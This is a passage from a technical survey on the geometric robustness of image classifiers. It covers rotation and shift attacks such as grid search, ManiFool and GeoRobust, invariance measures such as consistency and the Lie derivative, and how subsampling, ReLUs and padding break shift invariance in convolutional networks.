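Bounja and Sakat tested this on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 0.2 degrees and shifts of up to a tenth of a pixel. They used three approximations to pick the worst transformation for each of 512 pictures, then ran the network on the transformed pictures. The average margin was 4.69 with the purely linear approximation, 4.43 after adding separate kink corrections for the rotation and the shifts, and 4.34 with the full formula. The full formula changed the network's label for 51 pictures, compared with 41 for the separate corrections.

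Bounja and Sakat also predicted label changes for a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, on 256 ImageNetV2 pictures with 64 transformations each. The network had classified half of these pictures with a small margin. The formula was wrong in 10.2% of cases and the separate corrections in 12.0%. Always predicting "no change" would have been wrong in 18.7%. Finite differences, which run the network on a tiny step in each direction and extrapolate from the result, did slightly better than the formula, with 10.0% errors. This method took about twice as long per picture as building the formula (0.27 seconds against 0.14).

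The kink is real but probably explains little of the failure in the table above. At the unmodified picture, all the pixels sit on their kinks at once, but Engstrom and colleagues start from a random angle and random shifts, where the reading positions of different pixels pass whole-pixel values at different moments. The tested transformations were also more than a hundred times smaller than the usual 30 degrees. Even at that scale, most of the formula's remaining error on CIFAR-10 came from the network's own curvature rather than interpolation. Smoother bicubic interpolation largely removed the first-order kink effect in these tests.

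### Restarts and ManiFool

One way to improve gradient ascent is to run it from several random starts and keep the best result. In the one-dimensional example, ten starts would reach the high peak with a probability of 84% and need up to 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes, while the grid always finds it with 31 forward passes. Restarts turn the attack into worst-of-k with a local climb after each random try. The climb helps only where the loss rises smoothly from the random try to a nearby misclassification.

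Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, offered a more refined gradient method called ManiFool. Its aim is different: it looks for a small transformation that changes the label, not for the worst one within a fixed range. All rotated and shifted versions of a picture form a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all pictures. ManiFool tries to move along this surface to the nearest point where the label changes:

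1. Compute the gradient with respect to the pixels of the difference between the network's score for the current label and its score for a rival label.
2. Project that gradient onto the directions in which a small rotation or shift would change the picture. This gives the step u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f, where each column of J is the change in the picture per unit of one parameter.
3. Choose the length of the step by a line search, which picks the length that lowers the difference most, and add part of the previous step as momentum.
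4. Turn the step into an actual rotation and shift, apply it to the current picture and repeat until the label changes.
5. Do the same for each of the most probable rival labels and keep the smallest transformation found.

The product Jᵀ∇f in step 2 is the same three-number gradient that Engstrom and colleagues use. ManiFool also applies the factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹, which rescales the gradient according to how much each parameter changes the picture, so nobody has to decide how many degrees of rotation to treat as equal to one pixel of shift. Kanbak and colleagues added the line search and momentum after finding that they made the method more accurate and less likely to stop at a local minimum. Trying several rival labels also sends the search along several routes from the same picture, somewhat like restarts.

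Engstrom and colleagues object that, with so many local maxima, it's unclear how close ManiFool comes to what exhaustive search would find. They also find its distance along the surface harder to interpret than a range of degrees and pixels. Fine-tuning a network on ManiFool's transformations seems to make it less robust than training on worst-of-10 transformations does, and they blame the weakness of gradient methods. This is a good reason to doubt ManiFool's strength but doesn't measure it directly, since training results depend on much more than the attack. The label changes ManiFool finds are real, but the size of each transformation is only an upper limit on the smallest one that would change the label. ManiFool also starts from the unmodified picture, where the kinks of all the pixels coincide, so its first step may be less accurate than its later ones if it uses bilinear interpolation.

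### When the grid becomes too large

If each extra parameter, such as scale or shear, takes five values, a full test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures grows as follows when parameters are added to the usual three. The times assume a processor that classifies 2,000 pictures a second and a network that classifies every combination correctly.

| Parameters | Combinations per picture | Time for 50,000 pictures |
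|---|---|---|
| 3 | 775 | 5.4 hours |
| 4 | 3,875 | 27 hours |
| 5 | 19,375 | 5.6 days |
| 6 | 96,875 | 28 days |

On these assumptions, grid search for testing is easily feasible with three parameters, slow with four, and impractical with five or six unless the tester uses only about a thousand pictures. It is already too slow for training with three parameters, because it would multiply the training time by several hundred.

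*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeoRobust, a tool that searches rotation, shifts and scaling together using only the network's outputs, without gradients or a fixed grid. It treats the attack range as a box and tests the transformation at the centre. It then splits the box into thirds along each parameter, tests the new centres and chooses which smaller boxes to split next. It favours boxes whose centres have low margins and boxes still large enough to contain a much lower margin elsewhere. The method builds on the older DIRECT algorithm, which assumes that the margin has a maximum steepness (a Lipschitz constant) but doesn't require its value.

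A simplified version solves the one-dimensional example in at most nine queries, compared with 31 for the full grid. At each step it takes the largest boxes and splits the one with the highest loss at its centre. It tests 0, −20 and 20 degrees, then splits the left third first because of the low peak at −14, but still goes on to split the middle and right thirds. The last split tests 13.3 degrees, where the loss is about 1.2 and the predicted label is wrong.

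If the margin is continuous, GeoRobust will get as close as required to the worst transformation, because it eventually splits every box. This guarantee doesn't bound how long that takes. With n parameters and up to D splits along each, GeoRobust can use up to 3ⁿᴰ queries. Three splits cut a 60-degree range into pieces of 2.2 degrees, about the spacing of the usual grid, and allow up to 19,683 queries with three parameters and 531,441 with four. In the worst case, the number of queries grows as fast as in a grid search, so GeoRobust saves time only when it can postpone splitting most of the boxes.

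Wang and colleagues report that GeoRobust locates the worst transformation for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to high precision in a few seconds per picture on average. The 775-point grid would take about 0.4 seconds at the speed assumed above, so for three parameters GeoRobust's main advantage is finer resolution rather than speed. It also estimates how low the margin could go between the tested points, but the estimate relies on the slopes it has observed and could be wrong if the margin changes more steeply somewhere it hasn't tested.

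Evolution strategies also avoid gradients, but they too can get stuck at local maxima. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, the spread of the random draws tended to shrink to almost nothing, as happens when the search is stuck this way. The method therefore reset the spread once it had shrunk by as much as five failures in a row would cause. A more elaborate strategy for six parameters, which learns which parameters to vary together, needed six network runs per update and didn't converge in the two updates it was allowed.

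### Useful in training all the same

Yang and colleagues found that an attack too weak for testing can still be good for training. They trained a ResNet-32 on transformations found by taking five gradient steps from a random start. With the usual step size, five steps rotate the image by at most 1.5 degrees from that start. They compared this with training on the worst of ten random transformations and tested every network with grid search.

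With no other change to the training, gradient steps gave lower grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 than worst-of-10 (69.7% against 71.2%). The order reversed when the training included a regulariser, a penalty for giving different outputs for a picture and its transformed version. Gradient steps reached 77.8% against 75.9% for worst-of-10 with one such penalty, and 78.9% against 77.3% with another. The gain over worst-of-10 was larger on CIFAR-100 (52.6% against 49.3%) and under half a point on SVHN.

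Raising the number of random tries to 20 didn't close the gap on CIFAR-10, although it took about as much computing time as the gradient steps. The weak attack probably works here because training doesn't need the worst transformation of each picture every time. Each CIFAR-10 picture came up about 100 times during these runs, each time with a new random start, so training covered many parts of the attack range even though each climb was short. A test with a single start searches only the area near that start.

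## How invariance is measured

Grid accuracy counts a picture that the network mislabels from the start the same as one it mislabels only after a rotation or shift. To study invariance on its own, researchers compare the network's output on a transformed picture with its output on the original, whether or not the original output was right. There are several ways to do this, and they can give the same network scores as far apart as 94.5% and 46.3%.

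### The smallest transformation that changes the label

Fawzi and Frossard score a classifier f on a picture I by how far somebody must move the picture before the label changes:

$$\Delta(I;f)=\min_{\tau}\frac{d(e,\tau)}{\|I\|}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(I_\tau)\neq f(I)$$

Here e is the transformation that leaves the picture alone, I_τ is the picture after transformation τ, and ‖I‖ is the picture's L2 norm. The distance d(e, τ) is the length of the shortest path from the original to I_τ that passes only through other transformed versions of the picture. A path γ has the length

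$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\left\|\frac{d}{dt}I_{\gamma(t)}\right\|dt$$

The score of a network is the average over many pictures, and a higher score means more invariance.

In the earlier example of a 224×224 picture whose left half is black and right half white, each pixel of shift to the right changes 224 pixel values from white to black, which adds √224, or about 15, to the path length. A four-pixel shift therefore has a path length of 60, although the straight L2 distance between the first and last picture is only 30. Dividing the path length by the norm of the picture (158) gives a score of 0.38. If the picture had ten such edges instead of one, and half its pixels were still white, the same shift would score 1.2. Because the score depends on the picture as well as the shift, it can't be read as a number of pixels or degrees, and two networks can be compared only if they were scored on the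 same pictures.

Clean accuracy predicts this score poorly. On MNIST, a small convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, and a classifier built on fixed, hand-designed filters had 0.8%. For shifts, the network had an invariance score of 1.7 and the filter-based classifier 2.1, so the classifier with slightly more errors was clearly more invariant. For rotations combined with changes of size, the network scored higher, at 1.9 against 1.8.

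The search behind these numbers moves in steps of half a pixel and 9 degrees. The usual grid search rotates in 2-degree steps, so this coarser search can miss a smaller rotation that already changes the label. ManiFool, the gradient method of Kanbak and colleagues, doesn't use a grid, but it can stop at a transformation that isn't the smallest. Kanbak's group compared the two methods on 1,000 MNIST digits. For rotations and shifts together, ManiFool's average score was 1.40 and the grid-based method's was 1.33. ManiFool took 3.6 seconds per digit and the grid-based method took 23.9. Across four sets of transformations, ManiFool overestimated the score by 1% to 9%. Engstrom and colleagues were concerned about how close ManiFool comes to an exhaustive search, and this comparison partly answers them, but only for a small network on MNIST.

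The size of the smallest transformation that changes a picture's label doesn't measure how common harmful transformations are. If only rotations between 3 and 4 degrees change the label, the picture gets a low score even though nearly every rotation is harmless. Kanbak and colleagues therefore also measured the path length at which half of all random transformations change the label. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, the two measures gave similar but not identical rankings of the networks' invariance. The residual networks ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better relative to the older VGG networks when the transformations were random.

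### Changed labels and changed probabilities

Consistency is simpler. It is the probability that the label stays the same under a random transformation, and its usual form for shifts is

$$\text{Consistency}=\mathbb{E}_{I,\Delta}\left[f(I)=f(T(I,\Delta))\right]$$

where T(I, Δ) is picture I after a shift by Δ, and the bracket is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, uses the same word for a slightly different quantity. He shifts each picture twice at random and checks whether the two shifted copies get the same label.

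Consistency can be measured by comparing each shifted copy of a picture with the original or by comparing two shifted copies, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose 20% of a picture's shifts change its label, always to the same wrong one. The first method gives a consistency of 80%, and the second gives 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Zhang reports 89.2% for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and Shifman and Weiss report 94.5% for a ResNet-50 at one-pixel shifts. The higher figure doesn't mean the second network is better, because the two measurements differ in the comparison, the size of the shifts and the pictures used.

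Azulay and Weiss measured the opposite of consistency, the probability that the top label changes. They made a pair of nearly identical pictures from each of 1,000 random ImageNet validation pictures, following one of four protocols. Of the three described earlier, one moves a crop diagonally and the other two move a small picture inside a black or a smoothly filled surround. The fourth keeps the small picture in place in the black surround and enlarges it by one pixel, for example from 100×100 to 101×101.

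They also measured how far the network's probabilities moved. If c is the top label for the first picture x, and x′ is the second picture, the mean absolute change is

$$\text{MAC}=\mathbb{E}\left|p_c(x)-p_c(x')\right|$$

Measuring the change in probability helps to rule out that the labels change only because two classes were nearly tied, say at 31% and 30%. The table gives both measures for pretrained networks from two software packages, Keras and PyTorch. Label changes are given as a percentage of pictures, and probability changes in percentage points.

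| Network | Label changed, crop | Label changed, black surround | Probability change, crop | Probability change, black surround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5 | 11 | 2.7 | 3 |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2 | 18 | 3.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14 | 29 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1 | 20 | 4 | 8.6 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8 | 19 | 4.5 | 7.9 |

The label changed much less often when the pictures looked like the crops the networks had trained on. In a separate experiment with the surround, the newer networks changed their label about 30% of the time for photographs shrunk to about 100 pixels and about 10% of the time for photographs of about 220 pixels. Under the crop protocol, the rate was close to zero for the pictures most similar to training photographs.

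The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but under the crop protocol one changed its label more than twice as often as the other. A failure rate therefore applies to a particular trained network, not to every network with the same architecture. The difference between the two networks also depends on the measure. With the black surround, the Keras version changed its label for 29% of pictures and the PyTorch version for 20%, but their probabilities changed by almost the same amount, 9.3 and 8.6 points.

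Probability changes also have a weakness, because they depend on how confident the network is. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 2 points above the other, and a shift reduces this lead to 1 point. The probability of the correct class falls from 88% to 73%, a change of 15 percentage points. Multiplying all the scores by 0.1 changes no labels, but the probabilities become 55% and 52.5%, a change of only 2.5 percentage points. The rescaled network appears six times as stable, although it makes the same decisions. Label changes don't have this problem, because rescaling that preserves the order of the classes doesn't affect them.

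Zhang computes the probability of the correct class under every possible shift of a picture and takes the standard deviation. This detects large changes in probability even in pictures whose predicted class never changes, which are perfectly stable when measured by consistency. The standard deviation still depends on confidence in the same way as consistency does.

### One network, four verdicts

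Random shifts give an average over all the shifts in the range. Shifman and Weiss also ask whether any single shift in the range changes the output, and call the result adversarial robustness:

$$\text{Adversarial robustness}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\min_{\Delta}\,\left(f(I)=f(T(I,\Delta))\right)\right]$$

The minimum is 0 as soon as one shift gives a different output, so adversarial robustness can't exceed consistency over the same shifts.

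They apply both formulas to the label and to the network's internal representation, a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that the network computes before it chooses a label. Other programs often use this representation for tasks such as image search. Some of the numbers nearly always change a little when a picture moves, so the researchers need a rule for what counts as a real change. Among the about 1,300 pictures of the same class, they find the one whose representation is most similar to the test picture's, then check whether a shifted copy of the test picture has the same closest match.

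The table shows results for ResNet-50, with crop shifts on 1,000 ImageNet pictures whose main object stays in view. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the output stayed the same, and each column has a different maximum shift.

| | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, random shift | 94.5 | 93.1 | 92.4 | 91.6 |
| Label, worst shift | 86.5 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 69.8 |
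| Nearest neighbour, random shift | 76.0 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 63.4 |
| Nearest neighbour, worst shift | 46.3 | 25.1 | 17.4 | 10.4 |

Under a one-pixel shift, the same network is 94.5% stable by one measure and 46.3% stable by another. The right measure depends on the use. For sorting holiday photographs, it is how often the label survives a random shift, but if an attacker can choose the shift, it is whether the label survives the worst one. Nearest-neighbour stability matters for image search, but it is the strictest measure, because a tiny change in the representation can swap two of the 1,300 pictures that are almost equally similar to the test picture, and a user may find both results equally good. Shifman and Weiss note this for DINOv2, a large vision transformer, whose retrieved pictures changed under small shifts but were still sensible matches.

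Comparing the results for random and worst shifts shows how the failures are spread over the pictures. A picture can be shifted by up to one pixel along each axis in eight ways, not counting the zero shift. This is how shifts are counted in the paper's theorem. If they were counted the same way in the experiment, and failures were independent, a picture's label would stay the same under all eight shifts with a probability of 0.945⁸, or 64%. The actual figure is 86.5%. For the nearest neighbour classifier, independent failures would give 0.76⁸, or 11%, and the actual figure is 46.3%.

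The failures cluster on certain pictures, even if the experiment didn't use exactly eight shifts. Each shift changes 5.5% of the labels on average, so two shifts could change at most 11%. Since 13.5% of labels change under the worst shift for each picture, the experiment must have used at least three. If failures were independent, 84.4% of pictures would keep their label under all of three shifts, and 79.7% under all of four, both below the actual 86.5%. With eight shifts, a picture that fails at all does so for about three of them on average (8 × 5.5 = 44 failures per 100 pictures, spread over 13.5 pictures).

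Some of this clustering comes from the measure itself. All eight comparisons use the same unshifted picture, so if the network happens to give that picture an unusual label, all eight shifted copies count as failures. The rest presumably comes from pictures that the network barely distinguishes from those of another class, where almost any small change can change the label.

Clustering also explains why the gap between the two rows for the label widens as the range grows. From one pixel to nine, consistency falls by only 3 points, but adversarial robustness falls by nearly 17, because a range of nine pixels contains 360 shifts and the attacker needs only one to succeed. An adversarial figure is therefore almost meaningless without the size of the range, while a consistency figure is only less precise.

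### Stable and wrong

None of these measures depends on whether the label is correct. A classifier that labels every image "goldfish" has perfect consistency and adversarial robustness because no transformation changes its label, but its accuracy on ImageNet is 0.1%.

Real networks can also trade some accuracy for stability. Zhang trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with randomly shifted pictures and made a second version that blurs its internal feature maps before sampling them more coarsely. With the strongest blur, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy on randomly shifted pictures fell from 93.8% to 93.2%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use, and readers couldn't see the tradeoff from the consistency figures alone.

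Worst-case accuracy deals with both at once, because the attacker's goal is now a wrong label instead of a changed one:

$$\text{Worst-case accuracy}=\mathbb{E}_{(I,y)}\left[\min_{\Delta}\,\left(f(T(I,\Delta))=y\right)\right]$$

Here y is the correct label, and the shifts include the zero shift. Grid accuracy is this measure with rotations added. Zhang computes the measure without rotations, for cyclic shifts on CIFAR-10. At the largest range, the network gets credit for a 32×32 picture only if it classifies the picture correctly at all 1,024 positions.

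Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness limit the range of worst-case accuracy but don't determine it. The ResNet-50 of Shifman and Weiss labelled 76.7% of the pictures correctly and changed its label for 13.5% under the worst one-pixel shift. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore between 63.2%, if all the changed pictures were correct at first, and 76.7%, if they were all wrong. Pictures near a class boundary are probably more often wrong at first, so the loss is likely smaller than 13.5 points. Worst-case accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the error is due to shifts, so a paper should report it with clean accuracy and a measure of stability.

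### The Lie derivative

The measures so far use only the network's output, so they don't show which layer caused a failure. Zhang also measures individual layers. Let F(X) be the feature map that a layer computes from picture X, enlarged to the size of the picture. He shifts F(X), computes F for the shifted picture, and takes the cosine distance between the two. If the layer is equivariant, the distance is zero.

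Tests that shift images by whole pixels miss some errors. Many layers apply a function called ReLU, which replaces each negative number with zero. ReLU treats every position separately, so applying it before or after a whole-pixel shift gives the same result, and a whole-pixel test finds no error in the layer. With a half-pixel shift, the order can matter. If two neighbouring values are 1 and −1, shifting by half a pixel with linear interpolation gives 0, and ReLU leaves it at 0. Applying ReLU first gives 1 and 0, and shifting then gives 0.5.

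Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid this by using infinitely small transformations, for which they need no list of shifts or angles. For a rotation, their method works like this:

1. Rotate the picture by a small angle t.
2. Run the network, or part of it, on the rotated picture.
3. If the output is still a map with positions, rotate it back by t. If it is a list of class scores, leave it alone.
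4. Take the derivative of the result with respect to t at t = 0.

If T_t stands for the transformation of size t, the Lie derivative of a function f is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}T_t^{-1}f(T_t x)$$

For an equivariant function, step 3 exactly undoes step 1, nothing depends on t, and the derivative is zero. The local equivariance error, or LEE, is the average of the squared derivative over many pictures, divided by the number of outputs:

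$$\text{LEE}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|\mathcal{L}f(x)\|^2/\dim(V)$$

V is the space of outputs. The attraction of the derivative is that it obeys a chain rule. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

$$\mathcal{L}(f\circ h)(x)=(\mathcal{L}f)(h(x))+df\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x)$$

The first term is the error that f adds. The second is the error of h multiplied by the matrix df, which describes how f enlarges or shrinks that error. Applying the rule repeatedly splits the error of a whole network into one term per layer. Gruver and colleagues did this for several pretrained networks, using 100 ImageNet images, and found that ReLU and similar functions contribute a surprisingly large share of the error.

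The shares can be misleading because Gruver and colleagues measure the size of each term, and terms can cancel. For example, if one layer creates an error of 0.5, and the next shrinks it to 0.1 and adds an error of −0.1, the two contributions have the same size but the network's total error is zero.

The Lie derivative of the class scores is their slope as the picture turns or moves. Like a first-order attack, it can miss failures far from the original picture. Gruver and colleagues call it "only a proxy" for global equivariance. They prove that if the derivative is zero for every input, the network is equivariant to the whole connected family of transformations, but a low average over test pictures does not guarantee this.

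Across 410 image classifiers, LEE showed similar trends to two measures that use larger movements. One is consistency under whole-pixel shifts, and the other is average error under random transformations of up to 10 pixels. This supports using LEE to compare networks, but it doesn't show that LEE predicts worst-case accuracy, since both of the other measures are averages.

LEE also has two technical problems. Gruver and colleagues use bilinear interpolation and take the derivative at the unmodified picture, where that interpolation is not differentiable. LEE depends on the scale of the class scores, as probability changes do. Dividing all the scores by ten makes Gruver and colleagues' LEE 100 times smaller without changing any predicted label.

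*Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) extends the method beyond image rotations and shifts to test whether a network behaves the same when the sampling frequency of its input changes.

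## Why convolutional networks are not invariant to shifts or rotations

Fukushima's intuition that position should not matter has a sound basis. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3×3 pixels, over its input and records in an output map how strongly the pixels match the filter at each position. The filter has the same weights everywhere, so when an object moves three pixels to the right, the filter's response to it also moves three pixels to the right. Many classifiers, including ResNet-50, end with global average pooling, which replaces each map with its average over all positions, so shifting the object should not change the label.

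This argument assumes that every layer keeps every position and that nothing happens at the edges. Ordinary networks break both assumptions.

### The proof for stride one

Azulay and Weiss make the argument precise. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x, and call it convolutional if shifting the picture by any distance δ shifts the response by the same δ. The response to the shifted picture is then r₂(x) = r(x − δ), and

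$$\sum_x r_2(x)=\sum_x r(x-\delta)=\sum_x r(x)$$

The last step holds because both sums contain the same values in a different order. The argument also holds for whole-pixel shifts when ReLUs are included, so any chain of convolutions and ReLUs is still convolutional. A network with stride one throughout and global pooling at the end therefore gives the same output for any picture and its shifted copy, even if the picture looks nothing like the training data.

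Azulay and Weiss checked this on CIFAR-10 with two networks modelled on AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network. Only one subsampled its feature maps. Both were about 80% accurate, and the one without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for shrunken pictures on a black background, a kind of image it had never trained on.

Invariance did not reduce accuracy in this comparison, although 80% is low for CIFAR-10. Removing subsampling does, however, require much more computation. A typical network halves the width and height of its maps five times, so without subsampling its last layers would process 1,024 times as many positions. Azulay and Weiss consider this infeasible for larger pictures.

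### How subsampling breaks it

Max-pooling, a common way to shrink a map, takes the largest value in each small window. With a window of two and a stride of two, it works on pairs. Zhang gives this example:

| | Input row | Output of max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Shifted by one (cyclic) | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

The average of the output doubles from 0.5 to 1, so global average pooling doesn't repair the damage.

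Zhang splits max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping ones, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. This step is equivariant. The second step keeps every second value, which breaks the equivariance. Before the shift it keeps 0 1 0 1, and after the shift it keeps the other four values, which are all 1. The same happens in a convolution with a stride of two. A vision transformer also subsamples in its first step, when it cuts the picture into patches.

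Sometimes the outputs before and after a shift have no values in common. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same pooling to the row 0, 1, 2, 3, … The output is 1, 3, 5, …, but after a one-pixel shift it is 2, 4, 6, …, so no shift of the first output can produce the second.

If a layer halves the resolution of an image, a one-pixel shift of the image should shift the layer's output by half a position, but the output grid has no half positions. For this reason, Zhendong Zhang (2021) argues in *Frequency Pooling* that one can't define equivariance for a subsampling layer without also choosing how to upsample its output to the original size.

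In the max-pooling example, shifting the input by an even number of pixels only shifts the output. A shift by two gives 1 0 1 0, which is the original output moved by one place. After each further halving of the resolution, the shift must be a multiple of twice as many pixels for this to hold. Zhang (2019) found this pattern in a VGG network for CIFAR-10. Every layer before the first subsampling was exactly equivariant to all cyclic shifts, but later layers were exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 2, then 4, and so on up to 32. Because the images are 32 pixels wide, the last layers are guaranteed to be equivariant only to the zero shift, out of 1,024 possible cyclic shifts.

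Azulay and Weiss give a total subsampling factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2. The architecture therefore guarantees exact invariance only when the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 60 pixels, which is true of one shift in 3,600. Networks still give the same label after most one-pixel shifts, but this is a result of training.

The effect of the stride also shows up in measurements. Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, placed 200 cut-out objects at every possible position on a white 224×224 background and compared the features that pretrained networks computed for each position. The similarity of the features formed a clear grid when plotted against position. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* finds a similar pattern in VGG-based networks that end in global average pooling. The accuracy of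 these networks peaks when the shift lines up with the pooling stride and dips in between.

### When subsampling is harmless

Keeping only every second value of a feature map, as a stride of two does, loses no information if the map varies slowly enough. By the sampling theorem, the samples determine the whole map if each of its frequency components has more than two samples per cycle, which at this stride means a period longer than four positions.

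When a layer samples a ripple too coarsely, the ripple turns into a slower one. This is called aliasing. For example, a wave that repeats every 3 positions has the same values at the even positions as a wave that repeats every 6. Aliasing also makes wheels seem to turn backwards in films when the camera takes too few frames per turn.

Azulay and Weiss call a feature map with subsampling factor s shiftable if the values at the kept positions xᵢ are enough to compute the response everywhere by interpolation:

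$$r(x)=\sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)$$

B is a fixed function that determines how much each kept value contributes to the positions around it. By the sampling theorem, a map is shiftable exactly when it has no ripple too fast for the stride. To see that the pooled sum of a shiftable map is invariant, add up the response over all positions:

$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

The first step inserts the definition and swaps the order of the two sums. The inner sum then adds up all the values of B, which gives the same number K for every kept position. By the proof for stride one, the left side doesn't change when the picture shifts, so the sum over the kept positions on the right can't change either.

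Under the proof, individual values can change while their sum stays the same. Suppose a detector for car wheels responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre, so its map contains a single 1. With a stride of two, the sum is 1 if the wheel is at an even position and 0 if it is at an odd one. A less precise detector might give 1, 2, 1 around the wheel. The layer then keeps either the 2 or the two 1s, so the sum is 2 in both cases. Even this broader response varies too fast to be shiftable, so the sum can sometimes stay the same under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

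### Why blurring first is not enough

The obvious remedy is to blur each map before sampling it, and blurred pooling layers do this. One blur would be enough if all the later layers were linear, because a linear layer can't create fast ripples that its input lacks. A ReLU can, because it cuts off part of a wave and leaves a sharp corner. Azulay and Weiss show the effect with a single bright pixel:

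| | Signal | Sum | Signal shifted by one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before blurring | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| After blurring with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| After keeping every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| After a ReLU with a threshold of 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

The blur works as intended, since the sums still agree after sampling. The ReLU then removes every value below 5, which erases the first signal and leaves the 6 in the second. (A ReLU in most networks would also subtract the 5, which gives sums of 0 and 1, but the problem is the same.)

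Even an ideal filter, which removes all frequencies above the limit and keeps the rest, doesn't help. With this filter, one sampled signal has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, while the shifted one has two central values of about 0.64 with smaller positive and negative values around them. Both add up to exactly 1, but a ReLU with a threshold between 0.64 and 1 keeps the first signal's peak and erases the second signal.

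ReLUs commute with whole-position shifts but not with fractional ones, so subsampling and ReLUs together make a network more sensitive to shifts than either does alone. Without subsampling, shifting the image by one pixel shifts the features in every layer by a whole position. After the first layer with a stride of two, the same shift moves the features by half a position, and every later ReLU can add an error.

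The size of the error depends on the network's learned weights and thresholds. In the table, a threshold of 0 would have left both sums at 8. Azulay and Weiss conclude that blurring before subsampling cannot guarantee invariance by itself. Michaeli and Soudry still name downsampling and nonlinear layers as the two sources of aliasing in their 2025 survey of earlier work.

### Sensitivity grows with depth

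If every subsampling step and every later ReLU can add an error, deeper layers should be more sensitive to shifts. Azulay and Weiss tested this on three pretrained networks. They trained a new classification layer on the output of an intermediate layer and measured how often shifting the crop by one pixel changed the predicted label. The label changed less than 5% of the time for early layers, and the rate rose with depth.

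This experiment has a weakness because a classifier built on an early layer is probably much less accurate than the full network and relies on simpler features, which may be stable for reasons unrelated to subsampling. Zhang's comparison of internal maps avoids this problem because it doesn't involve labels. In his VGG network, the mismatch between a shifted map and the map of a shifted picture was zero before the first subsampling step and grew with each one.

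Azulay and Weiss also looked at feature maps for one picture at several heights in the frame. In VGG16, the last layer's response was blurry, and its sum seemed to stay about the same across heights. The two newer networks had sharper responses, and some of their final maps responded to the object at one position but not at another.

Lee and colleagues go further and conclude that the most accurate networks, such as ResNet-50, are more fragile than simpler ones such as AlexNet. Their numbers only partly support this. They measured how similar an object's features are to its features at the centre of the frame, with 1 meaning identical. For the larger objects, the average similarity was 0.961 in ResNet-50's last layer, compared with 0.977 in AlexNet's second-to-last layer and 0.955 in its last. Of the two AlexNet layers, the last is the closer match to the layer they used in ResNet-50.

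### The image border

The stride-one proof also assumes that the filter treats every pixel alike, which is not true near the edge of a picture. For example, a filter with weights 0, 0, 1 copies the third pixel in its window. On a row of five pixels without padding, the window fits in three places, so the filter copies only pixels 3, 4 and 5. The responses to a bright spot then sum to 0 if the spot is at pixel 1 or 2, and to 1 if it is anywhere else. The output of a network with one layer, global pooling and no subsampling can therefore still depend on whether the spot is on the left or the right.

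Most networks pad each map with a border of zeros to keep it from shrinking. One zero on each side is usual for a filter of width three, but in the example this still leaves pixel 1 without a response. With two zeros on each side, every weight would pass over every pixel, and the sum would be 1 wherever the spot is.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that convolutional networks use these boundary effects to learn filters that respond only at particular absolute positions. Each layer of 3×3 filters spreads the border's influence one position further inward, so ten layers at full resolution spread it 10 pixels. After the resolution has been halved five times, one position corresponds to 32 pixels, and ten layers would spread it 320 pixels, more than the width of a standard ImageNet picture.

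Zero padding also gives a network information about position. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), which studies networks that generate images, points out that the number of zeros in a patch reveals how close the patch is to the boundary. A network can therefore treat corners, edges and the interior differently.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured how much of this information pretrained classifiers contain. They froze VGG16 and ResNet-152 and trained a single small convolutional layer, without padding, to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the frozen network's features. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is chance:

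| Features used | Photographs | All-black pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The picture itself | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG16 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The all-black pictures contain nothing that could reveal a position, so the position information must come from the network. It also increases with depth, as the correlation was 0.10 using only the first of VGG16's five blocks and 0.66 using only the last.

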